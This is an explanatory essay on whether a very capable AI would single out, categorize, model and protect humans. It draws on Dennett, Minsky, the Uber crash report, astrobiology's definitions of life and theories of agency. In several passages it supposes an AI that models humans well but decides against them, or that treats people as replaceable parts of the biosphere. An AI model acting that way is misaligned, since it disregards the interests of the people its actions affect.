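# Would a highly capable AI recognize humans as agents worth modeling and protecting?

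## The question and the steps from noticing a human to protecting one

The question of whether a highly capable artificial intelligence (AI) would recognize humans as agents lies between the philosophy of mind and AI safety, the field that studies how to keep powerful AI systems from doing harm. An agent here is a system that acts on what it detects and steers outcomes toward goals. An AI cannot deliberately protect people it has not distinguished from their surroundings. Yet people who hope that such an AI would spare humanity often assume it would recognize what humans are, and argue only about whether it would care. Philosophers, astrobiologists and computer scientists have worked on parts of this problem, many of them without considering AI.

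Suppose a mind quite unlike a human one has complete sensor data on a city, including the position, temperature and chemical makeup of everything in it from moment to moment. The data cover every resident, but nothing in them is labeled "person". Before the mind protects a resident for that resident's own sake, it has to do four things. First, it must single out individual humans from their surroundings. Second, it must place them in a category, such as living thing, agent or intelligent being. Third, it must model them as members of that category, using it to predict what they will do. Fourth, it must give their interests weight when it chooses how to act. Success at one step does not guarantee success at the next.

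### How each step can fail

An AI can fail to single out humans even with perfect data. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, Marvin Minsky (1985) has an imaginary critic ask why aliens could not perceive entire scenes as wholes, with no separate things in them. A mind like that might follow a city as one continuous flow of heat and matter and forecast the next day's electricity demand to the watt, without ever using the idea of a single resident. Minsky replied that such a mind would struggle to learn. A scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion subsets of features, and without some grouping idea like "object", no two experiences would be similar enough to learn from. If he is right, a capable mind will have objects of some sort, but they might be households, crowds or cells rather than individual people.

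A system can detect a person without correctly classifying them, as a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, showed in March 2018. A test car running Uber's experimental driving software struck a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the radar first registered a vehicle. The lidar, which measures distance with laser light, registered an unknown object, then a vehicle, switched several times between the two, settled on a bicycle, and returned to "unknown" 1.5 seconds before impact.

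The changing labels mattered because the software used them to predict movement. It assigned a goal to anything it classed as a vehicle or a bicycle, normally to travel along the lane, but it assigned no goal to objects it classed as "other" and treated them as standing still. Each time the label changed, the software also stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. Misclassification was only one factor in the crash. NTSB investigators named the human operator, who was looking at a phone, as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak safety procedures among the contributing factors.

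In the same software, modeling could fail even after categorization had succeeded. When the software correctly labeled someone a pedestrian, it assigned that person no explicit goal unless a crosswalk was nearby. It could predict a path from the person's recent motion, as one might for a rolling ball, but it did not represent the person as trying to cross the street.

The last failure, modeling an agent well without protecting it, is much more familiar. A farmer who wants to be rid of rats thinks about what a rat likes to eat, where it feels safe and what would make it suspicious, then places the poison accordingly. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) made the general point in passing in *True Believers*, where he noted that one can design better traps for mammals by reasoning about what the animal knows, prefers and wants to avoid. The farmer has singled out the rat, placed it among living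 things with aims, and modeled those aims well, which helps him choose better bait. People have treated one another in a similar way. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* notes, societies have routinely denied moral status to foreigners, racial minorities, women and disabled people, and those who denied it could usually predict, command and bargain with the people they excluded.

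This last step has two complications. First, a mind might keep humans safe without giving their interests any weight, as a shepherd guards sheep that are going to market. On one common reading, Kant likewise opposes cruelty to animals because it may lead people to mistreat other humans, not for the animals' sake. Such protection lasts only as long as the outside reason for it. Second, a mind might give human interests some weight, but too little to protect them. Utilitarians, for example, count a being's welfare along with everyone else's, and the welfare of others can outweigh it. A mind could therefore take all four steps and still decide against the humans.

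### Agents, moral patients and natural kinds

Some philosophers define "agent" more strictly than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* starts by defining an agent as a being with the capacity to act. The standard account explains action through intentions, although beings that cannot form intentions may still show some kind of agency. In the broader sense, an agent is a system that steers outcomes toward goals and acts on what it detects. This sense suits a question about unfamiliar minds because it does not assume a human psychology.

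It also covers very simple systems. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat agency as a profile across seven capacities, which a system can have to different degrees: representing its surroundings and itself, having goals, assigning expected values to possible behaviors, choosing among them, planning and monitoring its own conduct, learning from mismatches between expectation and result, and doing all this without outside control. A sponge larva scores low but above zero. It has only the precursor of a nervous system, yet it swims toward light, avoids immediate threats and finds a place on the reef to anchor itself. A grain of sand that followed the same path through the water would have no agency. On this account, humans and robotic vacuum cleaners are both agents, so a mind that recognized only that humans are agents would have noticed very little about them.

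A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally for their own sake. According to a Cambridge University Press text on moral status, only beings with interests can qualify. That would explain why paintings and cars do not, since nothing can go well or badly for them. A moral agent is a being that can act with reference to right and wrong. Most adult humans are both. A newborn baby is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent, and the same may be true of many animals. The distinction matters here because the sensor-rich mind might be neither, or might be an agent in the broad sense with no moral capacities.

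Recognition means placing a thing in a category and using that category to predict or choose. It does not imply caring about the thing. A farmer can recognize a rat without caring about it, and a chess player can recognize that an opponent wants the center of the board and set out to deny it.

Whether two very different minds would recognize the same things depends partly on whether the categories are natural kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) describes a natural kind as a grouping that "reflects the structure of the natural world" rather than human interests and actions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* contrasts gold with "footwear under $100". All gold shares an atomic structure, and a chemist who knows that a sample is gold can infer much else about it. The footwear category reflects a shopper's budget. An alien chemist would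 presumably arrive at the category of gold eventually, but would have no reason to group shoes by price. "Agent", "living thing" and "intelligent being" might resemble gold, or they might depend on human interests more than people like to think.

### Three ways to predict a system

Dennett also gave the best-known account of what it takes to model something as an agent. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he distinguished three strategies, or stances, for predicting what a system will do. The physical stance uses the system's material makeup and the laws of physics. The design stance ignores the physical details and assumes that the system will do what it is designed to do. Anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, though the prediction will fail if the clock doesn't work as designed. The intentional stance treats the system as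 a rational agent. The observer works out what the system ought to believe, given its position in the world, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

People can take all three stances toward a chess computer. Someone repairing it takes the physical stance when they find it unplugged, and someone rewriting its program takes the design stance. An opponent takes the intentional stance, working out the most rational move given the rules, the aim of checkmate and the information the machine has, and preparing for that move. By 1971, Dennett observed, the best chess programs had become too complex for even their own designers to predict from the design stance, which left the intentional stance as the only manageable one.

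The thermostat is an awkward case because an intentional description fits it but seems to add almost nothing. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett describes a thermostat that closed the switch at noon because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees, wanted it to be at 65, and thought that closing the switch would warm it. Bennett finds that such descriptions do add something when they unify behavior that has no other unity. An animal seeks food in many different ways, set off by different sensory inputs, and a purely physiological account is unlikely to find anything common to all of them that other behavior lacks. "It wants food" states what they have in common. A thermostat has only one route from a cold room to a closed switch, so there is little for the description to unify.

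Taking the intentional stance toward something doesn't commit the observer to treating it in any particular way. Dennett wrote that people adopt the stance toward chess computers for pragmatic reasons, whether or not the machines are conscious or have a place "in the community of moral agents". People can also drop the stance toward each other. In his example, an asylum attendant manipulating an obsessively contrary patient knows that the patient is a human being, but still predicts the patient's behavior much as a technician predicts a machine's.

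### What a very different mind might be

A mind can differ from human ones in its senses, its speed, its goals or how it came to know things, in any combination. Differences in senses may matter least. Dennett imagined human travelers reaching a planet whose inhabitants move about, multiply and decay but otherwise resemble nothing on Earth, and perhaps perceive by radar or cosmic radiation. He argued that the travelers could still predict them. If natural selection had shaped the inhabitants, the travelers could work out what endangered and what sustained them, and then what they would be likely to want and notice. The travelers would bring only the categories of rationality, perception and action from home. A visitor to Earth could apply the same method to humans if it had those categories and some reason to use them.

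A mind's speed affects which patterns it notices. To a mind that did a year's thinking in a second, a conversation might look as static as a coastline. Different goals could change what it notices even more. Minsky conceded that communication might be infeasible with aliens so advanced that their concerns were unintelligible to humans, but he hoped the two sides would still have some common ground in how they kept track of space and time.

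For AI, the difference that matters most is probably where the mind's concepts come from. An alien with no human contact would have to build a category like "person" from its own observations, if it built one at all. A large language model, the kind of AI behind current chatbots, learns from a vast amount of human writing, which is full of people who want things, fear things and explain themselves. It therefore has the category before it processes any sensor data. When such a model describes humans as agents, it may only be repeating what its developers put in, so its answer is poor evidence of what an alien would conclude. An argument that an alien would overlook humans is equally weak evidence about a system trained on human writing, although whether such a system would inherit kindness as well as vocabulary is disputed.

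Not every AI learns from human examples. Chai and Railton discuss AlphaZero, a program that reached championship level at chess and Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. Its developers argued that its play improved as they removed human input, though this was in board games, where humans had supplied the rules. Chai and Railton also mention newer "Absolute Zero" systems, which could extend self-directed learning to more domains. An AI could therefore lie anywhere between the language model and the alien, and could move toward the alien end as it learned more from its own activity.

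### The main answers

One answer is that any sufficiently capable mind will share the relevant categories. Minsky gave two arguments for a similar view. First, every intelligence has limited space, time and materials, and managing them requires ideas of things, causes and goals. Second, some simple ideas have no similar ideas that are also simple, so any search through simple ideas will find exactly those. With his student Daniel Bobrow, he had examined the first few thousand Turing machines, which are minimal models of a computer, in order of size. Most of them stopped, erased their input or looped. All those that did anything interesting performed the same counting operation. Minsky suspected that objects, causes and goals are as hard to avoid as counting, but he called his arguments "very weak" and thought they might hold only for the earlier stages of a mind's development. A mind could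 also have a concept of goals without judging that humans have them.

Others hold that no observer-independent fact settles whether a system is an agent. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay on Dennett written with AI safety in mind, reaches this conclusion, but adds that how well the intentional stance predicts a system is objective, given an observer and its powers. Dennett's own wording is more guarded. He calls belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon" but says only someone who adopts the intentional stance can discern it. The hard case for both views is an observer powerful enough not to need the stance, such as the superintelligent Martians Dennett imagined predicting people by physics alone.

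On a third view, a capable mind would share the categories, but they would not motivate it to protect humans. It would see that humans are agents, perhaps in finer detail than humans do, and would use that knowledge as the farmer does. Dennett's remark that the stance is independent of moral standing comes close to this view. Even Minsky, who was confident that aliens would think in ways similar to ours, expected conversation with them only "provided they are motivated to cooperate". This view is compatible with either of the others because it concerns how a mind weighs interests, which comes after the steps they address.

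## Why there is no agreed definition of life, and how astrobiologists search without one

Astrobiologists, who study whether life exists beyond Earth, have been looking for it since the 1970s and still do not agree on what counts as life. People easily tell dogs from rocks, but astrobiologists want to recognize organisms that may share no ancestry with any on Earth, and may not even have the same chemistry. An unfamiliar mind meeting its first human would be in roughly the same position, so even "living thing", which seems the easiest category to place a human in, could be hard for it to apply.

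### The NASA definition and five test cases

The best-known definition of life is NASA's working definition, "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution". The biochemist Gerald Joyce published it in almost the same words in 1994. Scientists intend it as a rough guide for research, so they can tolerate a few odd exceptions, but the exceptions include some very ordinary living things.

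"Self-sustaining" could describe an individual or a whole kind. A mule sustains itself by eating, drinking and healing, but mules as a kind cannot keep themselves going because they are the sterile offspring of horses and donkeys. For that reason, CUNY's *Definition of Life*, an astrobiology textbook chapter, does not count mules as self-sustaining. A single virus particle, by contrast, has no metabolism (the chemistry by which an organism turns food into energy and tissue) and cannot copy itself outside a host cell, but viruses as a kind persist as long as there are cells to infect.

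Fire is hard to exclude. The textbook fails it because a fire dies when its fuel runs out, yet the same chapter passes an imaginary 3D printer that copies itself from surrounding chemicals and would also stop when those ran out. Animals starve without food, so a rule that disqualifies fire for depending on outside supplies would disqualify people too. Without that rule, fire sustains itself about as well as the printer does. A crystal can last for billions of years, but it does nothing to maintain itself and, by the textbook's account, cannot make copies.

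The word "chemical" matters for software but doesn't settle any of these cases, which are all chemical systems. In the early 1990s Thomas Ray built Tierra, a virtual world in which programs copied themselves with small changes and competed for computer memory. Parasitic programs evolved that used other programs' copying code, and their hosts then evolved defenses. Under NASA's definition, none of this was life, however closely it resembled an ecosystem.

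Darwinian evolution requires copies that inherit variations, and some variations must lead to more copies than others. Viruses easily meet these requirements. A fire can start new fires, but a new fire inherits nothing from the old one, and how it burns depends on its own fuel and wind. Crystals come closer, because defects in a growing crystal can carry over into new layers, and the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith proposed that minerals were the first genetic material. Mules don't meet the requirements. Neither does any individual human, because only populations evolve, as the astrobiologist Sara Imari Walker points out in *AI Is Life*.

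| | Self-sustaining? | Chemical? | Capable of Darwinian evolution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mule | As an individual, not as a kind | Yes | No |
| Virus | Only with cells to infect | Yes | Yes, as a population |
| Crystal | No | Yes | Probably not |
| Fire | While fuel lasts | Yes | No |
| One human | While food lasts | Yes | Not alone |

One way to repair the definition is to reserve "life" for evolving populations and call their members "living entities". Cleland and Chyba (2002), in *Defining 'Life'*, object that this distinction needs some justification beyond rescuing the definition. It also leaves the mule's status unclear, because a mule belongs to no breeding population of its own. Counting everything descended from an evolving population as a living entity would include mules, but it would also include dead animals.

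Other definitions also have problems, because they include things that aren't alive. Those based on metabolism tend to include fire, and those based on thermodynamics tend to include crystals. If life is whatever organizes itself, it includes the Belousov–Zhabotinsky reaction, a mixture of chemicals that forms patterns on its own. A definition based on internal regulation could also include stars, because they hold a steady internal temperature for billions of years.

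The exclusion of single humans matters most for whether an unfamiliar mind would recognize people. A mind that applied NASA's wording strictly would count humanity as life but not any individual person. No astrobiologist would accept that result, so they must judge cases using something the wording leaves out.

### Collecting and mapping definitions

Edward Trifonov looked for what definitions of life have in common by analyzing the language of 123 of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Life*, he sorted their terms into nine groups, including matter, energy, reproduction, evolution and environment. He then condensed the collection into one line, quoted in Kee and McCrum's *Temporal Retention of Information as a Biosignature* (2026): "Life is self-reproduction with variations."

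That definition has the same problem with mules as the longer one, and it counts many more things as alive. Kee and McCrum argue that it fits Conway's Game of Life, a mathematical grid whose squares switch on and off by fixed rules. They welcome this result, though many biologists would treat it as a counterexample. Counting words can show which features people tend to mention when they define life, but not whether those features are essential.

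*What Lives?* (Bender, Kofman and colleagues, 2025) used language models to compare whole definitions. The team asked researchers in biology, physics, computer science and engineering to define life in about three sentences, without limiting the definition to life on Earth. They analyzed 68 answers, including two from their own members. When they sorted the answers by hand, the most common theme, which covered self-organization and other dynamics, appeared in only 29 percent.

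Three models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B) then scored every pair of definitions from −1 (fundamentally opposed) to 1 (fully aligned). Each pair's final score, r, was the average of 18 ratings, six from each model. The researchers converted r into a distance, √(2(1 − r)), which is 0 for definitions that agree completely and 2 for complete opposites. A clustering program started with each definition in its own group and repeatedly merged the closest groups. The researchers stopped it when further merging would have combined quite different ideas.

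That left eight clusters. The 24 definitions in the largest described life as a self-maintaining, goal-directed system that processes information, which is very close to defining life by agency. The 21 in the next largest described it as a physical process that organizes itself by using up energy. Together, the two clusters held 66 percent of the answers, which the researchers read as a sign of emerging consensus.

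A cluster of only two definitions sat at the far edge of the map. In one of them, Chris Fields wrote that "to be alive is to be considered alive by systems that consider themselves alive". On this view, there are no facts about life independent of the observers who recognize it. Although the cluster was small, 43 percent of all the definitions made life depend at least partly on an observer.

The evidence for this consensus is weaker than it looks. Bender and colleagues chose the respondents themselves and do not present them as a representative sample. Claude produced 7 clusters and Llama produced 11, and all three models gave the same result on whether to group two definitions together for only about 54 percent of pairs. More importantly, the models compared what the definitions emphasized, not whether they would sort the same objects in the same way. Two experts could both write about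 "self-maintaining systems" and still disagree about whether viruses are alive.

### Whether anyone should define life yet

Cleland, a philosopher, and Chyba, a planetary scientist, think that attempts to define life fail because we lack a theory of life. A definition spells out a concept that people already have. That is enough for "bachelor", because human convention settles who is a bachelor, but it was not enough for water before molecular theory. People could describe water as wet, odorless, tasteless and good for quenching thirst, but other liquids might share those properties, and different people would have chosen different lists. Alchemists called some strong acids waters, such as *aqua fortis* ("strong water") and *aqua regia* ("royal water"), and analyzing the word more carefully would not have shown them their mistake.

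Molecular theory settled what water is by identifying it as H₂O. That covered ice and steam as well as the liquid, and it explained why seawater differs from stream water. Cleland and Chyba stress that this was a discovery about water itself, so reflection on language could not have produced it. They think the study of life is still at the stage before such a theory. Each definition lists features by which people recognize life on Earth, but there is no theory yet to show which of those features are essential. Bats seemed more like birds than like rodents in the seventeenth century for much the same reason.

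Cleland and Chyba's argument depends on life being a natural kind, as gold is. They admit that it may not be one, in which case its definition will always be a matter of linguistic choice. They also don't want scientists to drop the word in the meantime. In *Why astrobiologists should NOT get rid of the term 'life'*, Cleland (2022) argues that nobody can define any natural kind term. Scientists use the word "water" successfully even though, she says, it does not simply mean H₂O, since a single molecule has no temperature.

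The philosopher Edouard Machery doubts that waiting will help. He argues that anyone defining life must mean either the everyday concept, which is impossible to define, or a scientific one, which is pointless to define (Machery (2012), in *Why I stopped worrying about the definition of life*).

His argument about the everyday concept relies on psychology. In experiments, people classify typical members of a category faster and more reliably than unusual ones. If they were applying a definition, everything that met it should count equally. According to the main theories of concepts, people instead compare a new thing with a typical case or with remembered examples, or look for the category that best explains its features. None of these theories requires all members of a category to share a property. Any definition of life would have to ignore many of people's judgments, and there would be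 several equally good choices of which to ignore.

A scientific definition might be achievable, but Machery expects each field to arrive at its own. Researchers who study life's origin need a loose definition that covers things simpler than a cell. Those who build artificial life should want a strict one, because nobody would believe a program was alive for passing an easy test. Evolution may be a useful criterion for a chemist who can watch molecules change in a flask, but it is of little use for a Mars lander with a few months to work. There would then be several definitions of life, with no reason to call any of them *the* definition. Dupré (2025) similarly argues that nobody should expect a definition at all.

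Machery and Cleland disagree about whether different sciences could come to share one concept of life, a question that future research could settle. Oceanographers and chemists study water for different purposes, yet both identify it as H₂O. A theory that explained metabolism, heredity and evolution together might likewise give biologists a shared concept of life. Machery replies that there is rarely just one useful way to classify things in nature. He may well be right about life, but his survey of today's disciplines does not rule out such a theory in the future.

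### The case for a working definition

A third group thinks that both arguments ask too much of definitions. Schoenmakers (2023) argues in *Scientific progress, normative discussions, and the pragmatic account of definitions of life* that pessimists assume a definition must sort every case correctly, while scientists mostly use definitions as tools. NASA's vague wording helps chemists and biologists work together even if they understand "self-sustaining" somewhat differently. Astronomers can study a planet around another star only through its light, so they need a narrower definition, based on the gases they would expect carbon-based life to produce. Neither definition has to be true of all life. *Is defining life pointless?* (Bich and Green, 2018) likewise defends definitions that tie criteria to something a particular group of researchers can observe.

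Some philosophers make the opposite complaint, that tools are not enough. Alba Amilburu and colleagues argue that biology needs a definition that separates the living from the nonliving in order to make progress in understanding what life is. Schoenmakers answers that biologists have already explained a great deal about living things without such a definition.

Both sides can cite NASA's Viking landers, which reached Mars in 1976. One experiment added nutrients to Martian soil, watched for gases that microbes might release, and got a positive result. Harold Klein, who led the biology team, later wrote that without the other instruments' data, scientists would almost certainly have taken this as evidence of life. But another instrument heated the soil and found no organic molecules, the carbon compounds on which all known organisms depend. Although its designers had not meant it to detect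 life, most scientists in effect used it that way, reasoning that no organics meant no life.

That reasoning was weak. As Cleland and Chyba report, later work suggested that the instrument would have missed about a million bacterial cells in each gram of soil, and later missions found organic molecules on Mars. The non-biological explanation may still be correct, because reactive chemicals in the soil could have produced the positive result. Schoenmakers could fairly say that every mission needs working assumptions about life, since its instruments have to look for something. Cleland could reply that this assumption closed a question too early. Both can be right, and the practical remedy is to treat no single criterion as decisive.

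### How to search without a definition

Cleland has since developed that remedy into a strategy in which missions search for anomalies. She proposed it at a workshop recorded in *A Discussion on the Chemical Origins of Life* (Rahm, Cleland and colleagues, 2026). Scientists would draw up two provisional lists for a particular environment, one of features that suggest life and one of features that suggest its absence. A familiar organism would match the first list, but a very strange one might well match parts of both. A conventional search would reject the strange organism, while Cleland would make it a priority for further study.

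This would change where missions go. At the same workshop, the chemist Valentina Erastova noted that the place with the most organic material is not necessarily the best place to find something unusual. A peptide (a short chain of amino acids) with a nonrandom sequence would stand out most where scientists already understand the background chemistry.

Another approach is to ask whether one specified metabolism could work in a particular place. A NASA-affiliated working group spent three years on how to judge whether a planet is habitable. Apai, Barnes and colleagues (2025), in *A Terminology and Quantitative Framework*, report its conclusion that there can be no universal definition of habitability without a universal definition of life. They instead combine a model of the likely conditions in a place, such as the Martian subsurface, with a model of the probability that the metabolism could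 work under those conditions. This partly answers critics who say that searches for life on distant planets test no well-defined hypothesis, because scientists can test whether a given metabolism could survive in a given place. A negative result, however, would not show whether other kinds of metabolism could survive there.

The most ambitious approach looks for signs that do not depend on any particular chemistry. Astrobiologists call these agnostic biosignatures. A biosignature is an observation taken as evidence of present or past life. *Substrate-Agnostic 3x* (Likavčan, 2026) describes one based on how complex the changes in a planet's light are over time. A more widely debated proposal is the assembly index, which comes from the assembly theory developed by Walker, the chemist Lee Cronin and their colleagues.

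### Building the assembly index

The assembly index of an object is the smallest number of joining steps needed to build it from basic parts, when each step joins two pieces and anything already built can be used again. The word ABRACADABRA makes a good example, with single letters as the basic parts:

1. A + B = AB
2. AB + R = ABR
3. ABR + A = ABRA
4. ABRA + C = ABRAC
5. ABRAC + A = ABRACA
6. ABRACA + D = ABRACAD
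7. ABRACAD + ABRA = ABRACADABRA

The index is therefore seven. Adding the letters one at a time would take ten steps, but reusing ABRA in the last step saves three. A row of eleven A's would need only five steps, because a step can join a piece to a copy of itself. Eleven different letters would need all ten steps.

A random jumble of letters can therefore score higher than a real word, so a high index cannot by itself be a sign of life. What calls for an explanation is a large number of identical copies of something that takes many steps to make. A single complicated molecule might be an accident. A trillion copies of it suggest that something keeps selecting and reproducing that molecule out of all the alternatives. Assembly theory combines the two quantities in one formula, which Walker (2026), in *Metrology of Complexity*, gives as:

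A = Σ e^(aᵢ) × (nᵢ − 1) / N_T

Here A is the assembly of the whole sample. The sum runs over each distinct type of object in the sample, aᵢ is the assembly index of type i, nᵢ is the number of copies of that type, and N_T is the total number of objects. A type with only one copy contributes nothing, because nᵢ − 1 is zero. Otherwise, a type's contribution rises in proportion to the number of copies beyond the first and exponentially with its assembly index.

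For molecules, the basic parts are chemical bonds. The amino acids asparagine and tryptophan have indices of 7 and 12, while ATP, which cells use to carry energy, has an index of 21. If a sample of 1,000 molecules includes 101 copies of tryptophan, they contribute e¹² × 0.1, or about 16,000, to the sample's assembly. The same number of ATP molecules would contribute about 130 million.

Researchers can estimate the index without knowing a molecule's structure. A mass spectrometer breaks molecules apart and weighs the fragments, and molecules that take more steps to build tend to produce a greater variety of fragments. According to Walker, infrared spectroscopy and nuclear magnetic resonance give consistent values. These instruments can detect a molecule only if the sample contains a great many copies, so a detection also means that the copy number is high.

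The proposed threshold comes from experiments that Stuart Marshall and colleagues published in 2021. They ran varied biological and non-biological samples through a mass spectrometer and estimated the index for molecules within a set range of masses. The biological samples gave a wider spread of values, and only they had values above about 15. The team concluded that detectable amounts of organic molecules above that level are a sign of life.

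The threshold of 15 comes from the samples tested, and no theory predicts it. Walker cites an estimate of 10⁶⁰ possible molecules with up to 30 atoms of carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and sulfur, and chemists have examined almost none of them. A score below 15 also does not rule out life. Asparagine and tryptophan are standard components of living things, yet both score below 15, so the test would miss an organism that used only small molecules.

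Martin Rahm, one of the workshop's organizers, suggested that some very simple molecules would be excellent evidence too. His example was a hypothetical four-atom form of nitrogen, which stores so much energy that he cannot see how a pool of it could build up without something making it. The astrobiologist Dirk Schulze-Makuch replied that whatever made it would presumably need complex molecules, so he would want to look for those as well.

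### Objections to assembly theory

Some critics say that assembly theory repackages older mathematics. Kee and McCrum cite three groups who argued in 2024 that it reduces to Claude Shannon's information theory, which measures information by how improbable a message is. A program that compresses files also looks for repeated blocks, so it could store the ABRA in ABRACADABRA once and refer back to it the second time. If compressed length and assembly index rise and fall together, the index may detect nothing that compression would miss.

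Walker replies that the older measures don't suit chemistry. Shannon's measure requires a probability for every molecule that might have formed, and nobody can list them all. Algorithmic complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object, and no general procedure can calculate that length. Methods based on compression require someone to decide first how to represent a molecule as data. She argues that the assembly index needs only the molecule, and that laboratories can measure it.

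Walker says that scientists cannot approximate algorithmic complexity in the systematic way that data analysis needs. But every compressed file sets an upper limit on that complexity, even if no one can tell how close the limit is. The impossibility of finding the *shortest* program also doesn't answer critics who compare the index with compression programs, because those run on ordinary computers. Her point about representation is stronger, although treating bonds as the basic parts is also a choice. If the critics are right, the theory loses much of its claim to have found something distinctive about evolved matter, but the measure could still be useful because the difference between Marshall's living and nonliving samples remains.

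Minerals pose a more direct problem. Robert Hazen and colleagues calculated in 2024 that some molecular clusters in minerals, which form without life, are as complex as large biological molecules. At the workshop, the geochemist Nita Sahai noted that minerals also grow, copy their structure with defects that resemble inherited variation, and change in response to their surroundings.

Walker responds that calculated values are not enough. Studies of mineral complexity often use the unit cell, the smallest repeating block in an idealized crystal, which nobody can observe on its own in a real mineral. Real crystals have random defects at many scales, so researchers must first establish how many true copies of a complex structure a mineral contains. She wants measurements to settle the matter and describes minerals as a frontier for the theory.

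The assembly index threshold of 15 came from organic chemistry in water. Using the index on minerals, or on any organisms in the liquid methane of Saturn's moon Titan, would require a new threshold. That requirement is reasonable, but it narrows what assembly theory can claim, because researchers set the first threshold by comparing living samples with nonliving ones, and nobody has living samples from an unfamiliar chemistry.

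### What these methods would detect on Earth

Most of these methods would detect life on Earth, but they could do so without showing whether people lived here. An alien probe that applied the assembly test to a human would find ATP and many other molecules above the threshold, but it would also find them in a spoonful of garden soil. A telescope that looked for oxygen could have picked out the planet soon after cyanobacteria began filling the air with it about 2.5 billion years ago, long before there were any people.

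A broad definition of life may not separate people from their belongings. In her essay on technology, Walker defines "life" as everything that the universe can produce only through evolution and selection. This includes ravens, pencils, satellites and ChatGPT, since none of them could exist without billions of years of evolution. She reserves "alive" for things that are actively carrying out evolution and selection, so a dead cat is life but is not alive. Likavčan takes a similar position, arguing that any sign of alien technology is also a sign of life.

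An AI that used Walker's broad category of life would count an apartment's tenant, the houseplant, the sofa and the software on the laptop. Her narrower term excludes the sofa but still doesn't single out the tenant. Walker thinks of living things as lineages of information that pass through individuals, and writes that "we are lineages, not individuals". An AI that cared about life in this sense might carefully protect Earth's biosphere while treating each person as a short-lived, replaceable part of it. Even an AI that recognized the tenant as alive would have little reason to protect them on that ground alone, since people who value life still kill bacteria when they clean a kitchen.

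Astrobiologists' tests suit their purpose, which is to find out whether a planet has any life at all. Finding a microbe would answer that question as well as finding a person would.

### Central cases and a sample of one

A very different mind might still recognize life despite the long dispute over how to define it, because nearly all the arguments concern borderline cases such as viruses, crystals and software. Machery thinks that defining life is a waste of time, but he still expects every scientific definition to count dogs, birds and plants as living and to leave out rocks and cars. If other minds have a category like life, humans could be near the middle of it even if nobody ever settles whether viruses belong.

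Machery is a little too confident in his list, though. Walker's scientific definition counts cars as life. Her distinction between "life" and "alive" softens the conflict, but her pursuit of a general theory still led her to reclassify something that most people regard as clearly not life. Molecular theory had a similar effect when it excluded the alchemists' acids. A theory that explained life well might reclassify other familiar things, and nobody can say in advance which ones.

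The other difficulty is that biologists have only one example of life to study. Every organism they have studied, including dogs, oak trees and bacteria, descends from a common ancestor that lived billions of years ago. Cleland warned the workshop that this single example may be unrepresentative. Studying more organisms with the same ancestor would not solve the problem, just as someone who had heard only English could not learn which features all languages share by listening to more accents.

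A larger collection of definitions has the same limitation. Even if the 68 researchers in the 2025 study had agreed on everything, they would all have learned the word "life" from the same family of organisms. Their agreement would be good evidence about the human concept of life but poor evidence about what a mind with a different history would find. The language models that compared their answers had also learned the word from human writing.

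An alien scientist would start with its own single example of life. To imagine how different that example could be, participants at the workshop considered organisms on Titan that live far more slowly than anything on Earth, and solid or electronic organisms that have no membranes and change individually instead of evolving over generations. A solid or electronic scientist might well define life as whatever keeps rebuilding itself indefinitely. Because humans age and die within about a century, it could reasonably classify them, like fire, as not alive.

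## Where one agent ends and its surroundings begin

An AI that could not decide whether humans are alive might look for agents instead, but it would first have to choose what to examine. In the late 1950s, David Rogers of Vanderbilt University filmed a human immune cell chasing a bacterium among red blood cells. The cell follows the bacterium as it zigzags, then catches and engulfs it (John Templeton Foundation, 2023). The cell looks like an agent, and so does the person it came from. For some purposes, so do the person's family and employer. A person and their phone might also be considered one agent, because the person can do things with the phone that they can't do without it. Complete sensor data on a city would include all of these candidates but would not mark where any of them begins or ends.

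### Four conditions for agency

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), proposed conditions that later researchers often divide into four:

1. Individuality: the system is distinct from its surroundings.
2. Source of action: the system does things, and things don't merely happen to it.
3. Goals or norms: its activity can succeed or fail by some standard.
4. Adaptivity: it adjusts what it does in light of that standard.

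The original paper treats the last two together and tests the conditions on several cases. Gas in a container meets none of them. It isn't an individual, because only the container holds it together. Other cases fail just one condition. A kitten warmed by its mother is an individual, and the warmth serves its needs, but the mother is acting, not the kitten. A person with Parkinson's disease produces their own tremors, but the tremors serve no goal. A bacterium that swims toward food meets every condition.

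It is hard to define what makes something the source of an action. A gliding bird is acting even though it supplies little of the energy that moves it. Someone diving off a cliff and someone falling off it move in almost the same way once they are in the air. Barandiaran and colleagues write the interaction between a system S and its environment E as two symmetric equations, dS/dt = F(S, E) and dE/dt = G(S, E). They add an asymmetric one, Δp = H(S), where p is a condition that affects how the other two work. An agent changes p at certain moments, as when the diver pushes off solid ground into free fall or the bird tilts a wing.

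The definition also requires an agent to draw its own boundary. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. If agents depended on observers in the same way, each observer would need another observer to draw its boundary, and so on forever. To avoid this, the definition requires a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down if cut off from the rest. A cell's chemistry builds its membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemistry going. Sunlight affects a plant but doesn't depend on it, so the sun is not part of the plant.

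Even if this rule is objective, it does not pick out a single unit. The processes can be chemical reactions, patterns of brain activity or social habits, and Barandiaran and colleagues expect most natural agents to involve several nested levels. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, argues that this approach, unlike definitions based on intention, can count groups and combinations of people and machines as autonomous agents. The rule is also hard to apply. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) recounts McGregor's criticism that the definition is hard to treat mathematically and that it would be better to interpret systems from outside, using the intentional stance.

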